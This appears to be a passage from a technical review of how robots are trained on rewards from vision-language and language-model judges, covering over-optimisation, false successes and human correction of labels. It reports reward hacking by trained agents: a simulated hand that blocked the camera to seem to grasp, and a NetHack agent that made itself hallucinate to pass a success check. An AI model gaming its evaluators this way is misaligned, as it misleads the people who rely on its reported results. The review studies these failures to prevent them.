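Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the errors are independent of quality, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving true quality if the errors are light-tailed, but eventually gives no improvement if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

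A robot's policy also changes during training, unlike a fixed set of candidates. Each round starts from the behaviour that scored well in the previous one, which can lead the policy to behaviour that neither the judge nor the reward model scores reliably.

### Measuring the rise and fall in language models

Researchers first measured over-optimisation carefully in chatbots. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, then optimised a language model against each small one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

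They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a number that grows as the trained model's outputs become less like the original model's. Writing d for its square root, they found that reinforcement learning gave

true score = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and the starting score is 0. The true score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and is back at 0 when log d = α/β. On this formula, a model that has drifted 2.7 times as far as the best distance has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline.

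The same formula can be used to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If a program retrains the reward model in k rounds during optimisation, and the constants stay the same, the final true score rises by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. They also note that fresh labels do not reduce the kind of loss in the best-of-1,000 example.

In these experiments the judge's scores were correct by definition, so the whole decline came from the reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. For a robot that learns from a VLM, the "true score" in the formula would only be the VLM's assessment of the robot's behaviour.

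The same problem occurs in some newer methods that train a policy directly on preference labels, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula fits those methods too. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

More labels help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with

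√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 1,000 labels to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent. The practical advice is to let the policy stray further as labels accumulate, but only in proportion to log M. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. These also used a large model as the truth, so extra labels may be worth even less when the judge has blind spots.

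The numbers from text experiments do not transfer directly to robots. Reward models in the 2022 experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700.

### People are not immune

The best-known case in robotics involved human raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters rewarded this, and the policy kept doing it.

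The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More labels from the same view would probably have reinforced the trick. A VLM that judges still images from one camera has the same weakness, so extra views or depth cues should help it too.

### Hallucinating the goal in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of text messages from the dungeon game NetHack, then fitted a reward model to its choices. An agent trained only on this reward earned a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

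In another task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. The game itself gave 50 points for reaching the oracle and nothing otherwise. An agent trained on this reward combined with the LLM-based one succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts. Agents without human demonstrations had previously made no real progress on the task.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached another monster without attacking and waited until the monster looked like the oracle. The success check used only the appearance of nearby characters, so it counted the task as complete.

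Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately led to unwanted behaviour together. The agent exploited a flaw in the success check, not in the LLM's preferences. An agent trained only on the game's reward never found the trick, and the agent that did seems to have learned the survival skills it needed from the LLM-based reward. LAPP, which adds a preference score to a hand-written robot reward, could in principle have the same kind of problem.

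The outcome also depended on how the researchers phrased the prompt. When they reworded it but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the oracle. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics, where VLMs can give the same trajectory different rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. Good behaviour with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a slightly different prompt will also work.

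### Why false successes do the most damage

A judge can miss a real success or reward a failure. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that rewarding a failure is worse, because it encourages the agent to repeat it. An agent that receives no credit for a success loses useful feedback but may still learn the task.

They tested this in three games, rewarding an agent according to how closely a VLM's internal representation of its behaviour matched that of an instruction. This older technique resembles the CLIP rewards that did badly against RL-VLM-F. The scores were often high even when the researchers reversed the behaviour, added "do not" to the instruction or swapped the order of two steps. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game, the agent earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

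Agents did worse with either of the two VLM-based rewards than with no bonus at all. They scored 49 and 41 per cent lower on average than agents that received a bonus for exploring new situations, while agents with no bonus scored 28 per cent lower.

Huang and colleagues then built artificial judges with one type of error each. One failed to reward some of the genuine subgoals. Another rewarded all of them but also gave a small reward, 0.1, in some irrelevant places. The false rewards hurt learning more. The comparison is not quite even, because the rate of missed rewards was a share of the rewarding states, while the rate of false rewards was a share of the whole map.

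Their remedy is a more restrictive reward. The agent receives it only once per instruction, when the match is very close, and receives less if that instruction has been triggering rewards often. In the grid-world game, this raised the score of one VLM-based agent from 12.4 to 37.5, though using the exploration bonus alone gave 55.5. In the Minecraft-like game Crafter, it lowered the same agent's score from 9.4 to 8.0.

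More recent experiments on robot arms support the same conclusion. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to judge whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over five training runs, the reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often gave the reward too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

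Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these mistakes by having a VLM rewrite the task instruction. Their program tested each new wording on a few recorded demonstrations, cut off at different points, and kept it if the results improved. Avoiding false successes counted 100 times as much as recognising real ones. In a task that involved moving a can, the VLM accepted 26.1 per cent of the unfinished clips as successes when given the original instruction. With the rewritten one, it accepted none but missed 31.2 per cent of the real successes.

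Those rates come from the same clips that the program used to choose the wording, so the zero is probably too optimistic for new behaviour. Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did learn better, which supports the idea that missed successes do less harm than false ones. Some of the instructions were wrong. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM classified it as red when the gripper was next to it.

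### Evidence from physical robots

The evidence from physical robots is thin. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot, with three training runs for each kind of reward. With the original instruction, the VLM often counted failures as successes, and the arm learned a weaker policy. With the rewritten instruction, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 per cent higher, and about the same as with a hand-written test for success.

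*RoboReward* (2026) documents mistakes that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, made when scoring recordings of real robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. It gave only 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer. Some of these mistakes occurred while a robot was learning from the scores.

Earlier sections described an arm that placed a bowl less reliably when it trained on RoboReward's scores, and another that pushed too hard when it trained on a VLM's preferences. These cases also show that a judge's mistakes can affect a real machine. None of the cases shows the full pattern, in which true performance rises and then falls as the judge's score keeps climbing.

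One reason may be that physical training is slow. A policy has less chance to find a judge's rare mistakes in a few hundred attempts than in millions of simulated steps. If so, the problem could grow as robots train for longer or do more of their training in simulators.

### Using several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. In the best-of-1,000 example, ten judges with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 2.3 to 3.1. If half of each judge's error variance were common to all ten, it would rise only to 2.6, and adding more judges could not raise it above 2.65. If the judges shared all their errors, it would stay at 2.3.

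A more cautious method uses the lowest of the judges' scores, so that a behaviour can't score well just because one judge mistakes it for a success. Aouad and colleagues cite studies of language models in which combined or deliberately pessimistic reward models reduced over-optimisation. But using the lowest score doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake, and Gao and colleagues suspect that real reward models have strongly correlated errors.

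It also matters whether a program uses several reward models or several labelling models. LAPP averages three reward models, which can smooth out their individual errors, but all three learn from one LLM's labels, so any bias in those labels remains. Several VLMs could also make the same mistake if they are all shown the same misleading camera angle.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Chatbot developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, and it did not raise the best true score at a given divergence. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

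Kwa and colleagues show why a penalty on KL divergence can fail when a reward model makes rare but huge errors. Raising the frequency of an action from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the reward model overrates that action by 10,000 points, the average reward rises by about 100, although 99 per cent of the behaviour is unchanged. The scores of the two language reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, so this failure may be uncommon in practice, but they did not test models that judge robot behaviour.

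Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents runaway scores, but a false success can still score as high as a real one. The VLM that judged the nut task could only answer 0 or 1, so a policy that finds an easy way to get a mistaken 1 would get no more reward for doing the harder task.

For robots, a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour also needs a sensible starting point, such as a policy that imitates demonstrations rather than one that moves at random. Even then, the judge may wrongly reward a step that is a normal part of the task. Every good demonstration of the nut task includes picking up the nut, so the penalty would do little to stop the arm from pausing there to collect a false reward. Using several judges doesn't help the penalty detect the mistake if they share it.

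### Regularised preferences in VARP

*VARP*, which gives the VLM a sketch of the robot's path, also changes how the reward model learns. Its loss is

loss = label loss − λ × (average total learned reward of the current policy)

where λ is a positive weight. The paper presents the extra term as a way to keep the reward model in step with the policy and to stop it from rewarding unsuccessful behaviour. As printed, however, the formula raises the learned reward for whatever the robot currently does, successful or not. If the robot has already found a false success, this could strengthen the habit.

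The published results do not settle whether the extra term helps with a VLM's errors. The separate test of the term used a scripted teacher, whose labels came from the true task reward. A measure of misalignment fell from 0.35 to 0.15 in that test, but the labels had no systematic errors for the robot to exploit. In the tests with VLM labels, success rates rose from below 50 per cent to around 80 per cent, but the robots were trained with both the sketches and the extra term.

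There is more direct evidence for the sketches, which raised the VLM's label accuracy from 68 to 84 per cent on attempts that ended in nearly the same state. Like the white lines in the grasping experiment, they give the judge information it was missing. They would not help with a shared error about something they leave out, such as force.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop before the decline, which works whatever the cause of the over-optimisation. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the learned reward keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how the limit should grow with the number of labels, but its constants come from text and it does not account for the judge's errors.

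A developer therefore needs a separate measure of success during training. A second VLM can provide one if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If both make the same mistakes, the second one's score will keep rising too, and the developer will train past the best point. Some errors leave no good stopping point. In the nut task, the arm never actually succeeded, so stopping sooner would have saved computing time but not produced a working policy.

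### Testing with the model that did the training

Training and evaluating a policy with the same model makes the policy look better than it is. In the best-of-1,000 example, the judge that chose the winner gives it 4.6. A new judge with independent errors would give it 2.3 on average, which is its true quality. If the new judge shares half of its error variance with the old one, it would give the winner 3.4 on average. Switching to a different model therefore removes only the exaggeration caused by errors the two models don't share.

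The same problem can appear in a results chart. The *VARP* paper defines "episode reward" as the total learned reward, so a higher value shows that the policy scores better under its reward model, not necessarily that it does the task better. Success rates are stronger evidence when they come from the simulator's record of where objects ended up. Evaluating the nut-fitting arm with its own VLM would have shown steady improvement, even though the robot never succeeded.

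An independent test can also be wrong. The success check in NetHack was separate from the LLM, but the agent still passed it without completing the task. Klissarov and colleagues discovered this by inspecting what the agent did, just as OpenAI had to watch the grasping robot to notice its trick.

The best checks use information that the training judge did not have. For the cup on the shelf, a camera at the side would show the gap, and a pressure sensor would show whether the shelf held any weight. People can inspect a sample of attempts for faults that no sensor measures, if they have a better view than the judge had.

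## How can a small amount of human feedback correct a model's labels?

If a person has time to label 200 pairs and a model can label 10,000, it makes sense for the person to label the pairs the model gets wrong, but those pairs are hard to find. Human labels can also be used to estimate how far off the model's labels are, though the best pairs for that estimate are different from the best pairs for training.

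### Sending uncertain pairs to people

In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) use a model to label every pair and ask people about only some of the doubtful ones. Their system, PrefVLM, uses LIV, which, like CLIP, scores how well an image matches a phrase. PrefVLM adds up the image scores in each 50-step segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred.

The program then checks each label against the reward model. Let P be the probability that the reward model gives to the segment LIV chose. Their disagreement is

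disagreement = −log P

which is 0.11 if P is 0.9 and 2.3 if P is 0.1. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, which changes during training, the program keeps the label. If it is above 6.9, meaning that the reward model gave LIV's choice less than one chance in 1,000, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. The pairs in between count as uncertain, and people label a random selection of them.

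The human labels also train two small layers added to LIV. The same layers learn to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images, which requires no labels. Without this second task, the robot's success rate rose and then fell, because the human labels came from an earlier, worse policy.

On five MetaWorld tasks, PrefVLM did as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000. PrefVLM needed only 500 when it started with layers trained on a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer. Human labels helped more on uncertain pairs than on random ones. The filter made little difference without human labels. It compared LIV with a reward model that had learned from LIV, and Ghosh and colleagues found that this amplified the errors.

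The paper calls its labels human but describes no participants. MetaWorld experiments usually use a scripted teacher, so the reduction in labels could differ with real people. For a successor called ROVED, Ghosh and colleagues refer instead to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large VLM. If it is a VLM, the corrections involve no human feedback. They report that ROVED needs 50 to 80 per cent fewer oracle labels for the same performance.

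### Pairs that a model cannot answer

SPEAR, from Wu and colleagues, is for cases in which the VLM itself is the expensive rater. A common way to save queries is to pick the pairs from which the reward model should learn most. These pairs often look alike, so the VLM abstains and the query is wasted. SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer, and ranks the pairs by

score = predicted chance of an answer × expected information gain

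A robot needed 960 queries with SPEAR to learn to open a drawer in 30 per cent of attempts, compared with 1,640 with the random pairs of RL-VLM-F. The VLM abstained on 30 per cent of SPEAR's pairs and 56 per cent of the random ones. Both robots had therefore learned from roughly 700 usable labels, so nearly all of the reduction in queries came from fewer abstentions.

In another test on the drawer, a program imitated the VLM's errors and abstentions. Choosing pairs by information gain alone led to a final success rate of 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for random choice and 81 per cent for the combined score.

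In SPEAR, the VLM labels every pair. On a physical robot, it made 500 to 720 comparisons for each task, and people only put the object back between attempts. SPEAR makes using a VLM more efficient, but without human labels it cannot correct the VLM's mistakes. The informative pairs that SPEAR skips might be good ones for people to label, although people may also find the two behaviours in each pair hard to tell apart.

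### Models propose and people choose

A few human judgements can achieve more if the options people judge are good to begin with. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) present a method called LGPL in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*. A user describes a manner of walking, such as "playful", and GPT-4 proposes four gaits for Pupper, a small four-legged robot. Each gait is a list of five numbers that set the speed, the tilt of the body and the choice between trotting, pacing and bounding. Pupper's policy can already follow any such list, so the robot can demonstrate all four gaits without further training.

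The user ranks the four gaits, which gives six pairwise comparisons. The program cuts each demonstration into short stretches and treats any stretch of a higher-ranked gait as better than any stretch of a lower-ranked one. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the five numbers that best fit the ranking.

Five people tried this with two descriptions each and compared the result with three alternatives. They preferred LGPL's gait in 77 per cent of comparisons and gave it an average rating of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.0 for a gait learned from ranking four random ones, 3.9 for GPT-4's first choice, and 4.2 for GPT-4's choice after people corrected it in words.

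Clark and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could rank the gaits it proposed. An expert defined the ideal gait for each of five moods, such as "happy" and "scared", and a program ranked GPT-4's proposals by that definition. Eleven people gave the resulting gaits an average score of 5.5. When GPT-4 ranked its own proposals instead, the average fell to 3.9, lower than the 4.3 for its first choice with no ranking. GPT-4 was useful for proposing gaits but poor at choosing between them, perhaps because it ranked lists of numbers and not videos.

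*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way but has the LLM write reward code. The LLM writes six reward functions, the program trains a robot on each, and a person watches videos of the six results and picks the best and worst. The program sends the reward functions behind those two videos back to the LLM, with a record of how their terms changed during training, and asks for six new ones. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

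Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons. Each round takes nine, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest. Five rounds take 45, and the final choice adds four. The person makes 11 choices, but the program has to train 30 policies to produce the videos.

When a script gave the feedback instead of a person, ICPL beat PEBBLE and two similar methods on all seven of the harder tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least 30-fold. But most of the advantage came from the LLM's knowledge of how to write rewards. The best of 30 reward functions the LLM wrote without any feedback also beat the other three methods on all seven tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons.

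The gain over those unguided functions is a better measure of what feedback added. Across five tasks, the gain averaged 27 per cent with the script and 18 per cent with five volunteers. Much of that came from a quadcopter task on which scores varied greatly between runs, and without that task the averages fall to 21 per cent and 9 per cent. The comparison favours the script, because it made its choices using the same score that was used to measure the results.

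Human choices had a clearer benefit when the goal was hard to score. When the LLM was asked to make a simulated humanoid jump like a person, its early reward functions often produced a hop with one leg raised. When a volunteer guided the LLM, the humanoid learned to bend and push off with both legs, and a clear majority of 20 other volunteers preferred this jump to the one produced without guidance. But Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because viewers could not tell from the video whether it was obeying.

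### Correcting a rough reward

Human labels can also correct a reward that somebody wrote in advance. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, did this without a language model as judge. Their robot trains on

reward = prior reward + learned correction

The program keeps the prior reward fixed and fits the correction so that the sum of the two explains the preference labels. It therefore has to learn only what the prior gets wrong.

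Five volunteers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to open a window, with a limit of 400 comparisons. The prior rewarded the gripper for being close to the window but not for opening it. With the volunteers' corrections, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE under the same limit. However, the screen showed a total reward above each clip as "a soft reference", which may have influenced the volunteers' choices.

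A good prior also made learning less sensitive to mistaken labels. Cao and colleagues showed this on a button-pressing task by reversing some of a script's labels:

| Labels reversed | No prior | Hand-written prior | Prior written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% success | 99% | 91% |
| 15% | 2% | 46% | 49% |

Even with a prior, success roughly halved when the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, so a small set of corrections has to be fairly accurate. The prior could be a reward learned from a VLM's labels, which people would then correct, but Cao and colleagues did not try this.

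The amount of real human feedback behind all these results is small:

| System | Human feedback for one task | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| PrefVLM | 1,000 labels for uncertain pairs | None described |
| SPEAR | None | None |
| LGPL | One ranking of four gaits | 5 |
| ICPL | 11 choices between videos | 7 |
| Residual reward | 400 comparisons | 5 |

### Confident mistakes

PrefVLM's filter finds pairs on which LIV and the reward model disagree, so it misses any mistake they share. For example, if a VLM rates a gripper on the handle of a closed drawer above a half-open drawer, the reward model learns the same preference. The disagreement is then small, and the program keeps the label without showing the pair to a person.

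Abstentions don't identify every mistake either. On the most similar images from the football task, the five VLMs that Wu and colleagues tested were right on only 54 per cent of the pairs they did answer, even with a cautious prompt.

Suppose a VLM labels 10,000 pairs. It has low confidence on 2,000 of them and labels 40 per cent of those wrongly, or 800. It has high confidence on the other 8,000 and labels 5 per cent of those wrongly, or 400. If people relabel every low-confidence pair correctly, accuracy rises from 88 to 96 per cent. But the 400 high-confidence errors remain, and they may all involve the closed drawer.

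To find such mistakes, people also have to check some pairs at random, including pairs the model is confident about. If 5 per cent of the model's confident labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. One mistake isn't enough to establish a pattern, but the researcher can investigate whether there is one.

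A program can favour uncertain pairs and still estimate the error rate fairly, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which is about comparing language models, sets a separate probability of sending each pair to a person, chosen to fit a budget.

In the example, the program could send each unsure pair to a person with a probability of 10 per cent and each confident pair with a probability of 2.5 per cent. People would then check about 200 of each. On average, they would find 80 mistakes among the unsure pairs and 10 among the confident ones. Each checked unsure pair represents 10 pairs and each confident one represents 40, so the estimated number of mistakes is

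80 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 1,200

or 12 per cent of the total, which is correct. Ignoring the weights would give 90 mistakes in 400 pairs, or 22.5 per cent.

### How many pairs to check

For a simple random sample of n pairs, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on an agreement rate p is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model and a person agree on 80 per cent of 100 pairs, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The last column below assumes 26 seconds a pair, the average in the FARPLS study.

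| Pairs checked | Margin at 80% agreement | One person's time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 43 minutes |
| 400 | 4 points | 2.9 hours |
| 1,600 | 2 points | 11.6 hours |

With 15 pairs, the number of expert preferences in PrefCLM's optional filter, the margin would be about 20 points.

A check of 100 pairs can distinguish a good judge from one that guesses, but not a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled. How good 80 per cent is depends on how often people agree with each other.

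A random sample also gives little information about rare situations. If wheelchair users appear in 2 per cent of pairs, a sample of 400 will contain only about eight such pairs, so a researcher has to deliberately sample more of them and report the result separately.

### Combining a few human labels with many predicted ones

A small sample of human labels can correct an average calculated from the model's labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method. For a simple average, it takes the average of the model's labels over a large set and subtracts the model's average error on a small set that people have also labelled. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

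Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people would prefer policy A's behaviour to policy B's. A VLM compares 10,000 pairs and picks A in 62 per cent of them. If the researcher treats the VLM's choices as human preferences, this figure has a margin of error of only one point, so A appears clearly better.

People then label 200 separate pairs, chosen at random, which the VLM labels too. They disagree with it on 40 pairs, or 20 per cent. In 28 of these the VLM picked A and the person picked B, and in the other 12 it was the reverse. People therefore picked A in 16 fewer pairs than the VLM did, which is 8 per cent of 200. The corrected estimate is

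62 − 8 = 54 per cent

The margin has to allow for chance in both samples:

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of the errors / 200 + variance of the VLM's choices / 10,000 )

An error counts as 1 if only the VLM picked A, −1 if only the person did, and 0 if they agreed. The variance of the errors is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194, and the variance of the VLM's choices is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The margin of error is 0.062, or about 6 percentage points. People's true preference for A could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 60 per cent, so the data do not establish that A is better.

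The predicted labels made the estimate somewhat more precise. With 200 human labels and no VLM, the margin on a figure of 54 per cent would be 6.9 points. Adding the 10,000 predicted labels reduced it to 6.2. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 250, so the predicted labels replaced about 50 human ones. Even a million predicted labels would replace only about 57, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the VLM's errors from just 200 human labels.

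A better judge would help much more. If the VLM disagreed with people on only 5 per cent of pairs, with equally many errors in each direction, 200 human labels combined with the VLM's labels would be as informative as about 900 human labels alone. When the two policies are evenly matched, the basic formula has no advantage over human labels alone at 25 per cent disagreement, so a judge that agrees with people about 74 per cent of the time, as GPT-4.1 did in Gran Turismo, would not help.

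*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids the risk of making the estimate worse by multiplying the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as human labels alone. In the example, if the VLM also picked A in 62 per cent of the 200 checked pairs, the best weight is about 0.6. This weight would make the 200 human labels as informative as about 310 and reduce the margin of error to 5.6 points, which is still too large to establish A's lead.

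Robotics researchers have applied the same mathematics to simulators. SureSim, from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), runs a policy on a real robot in a few situations and repeats those situations in simulation. It then uses the differences between the real and simulated outcomes to correct the average from many more simulated runs.

The basic method requires a random sample. PrefVLM selects pairs the model seems likely to get wrong, so the average error on those pairs would overstate the model's average error across all pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind also assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier answers. A program that uses earlier answers to choose new pairs needs a different calculation.

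Testing the model requires human labels that it has not learned from. A VLM fine-tuned on 200 human labels and tested on the same 200 will look more accurate than it is. A researcher with 400 labels might therefore use 200 to correct the model and keep 200 for the final test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends sampled human labels as one way to evaluate a policy trained on a learned judge's scores.

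Prediction-powered inference corrects only the average. In the example, it shows that the VLM's labels are biased towards A by about 8 points, but it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on them would still learn the bias. The correction also applies only to the behaviour that people sampled. If further training leads policy A to new behaviour that the VLM wrongly prefers, the old 200 labels will not reveal the error, and people will have to label a new sample.
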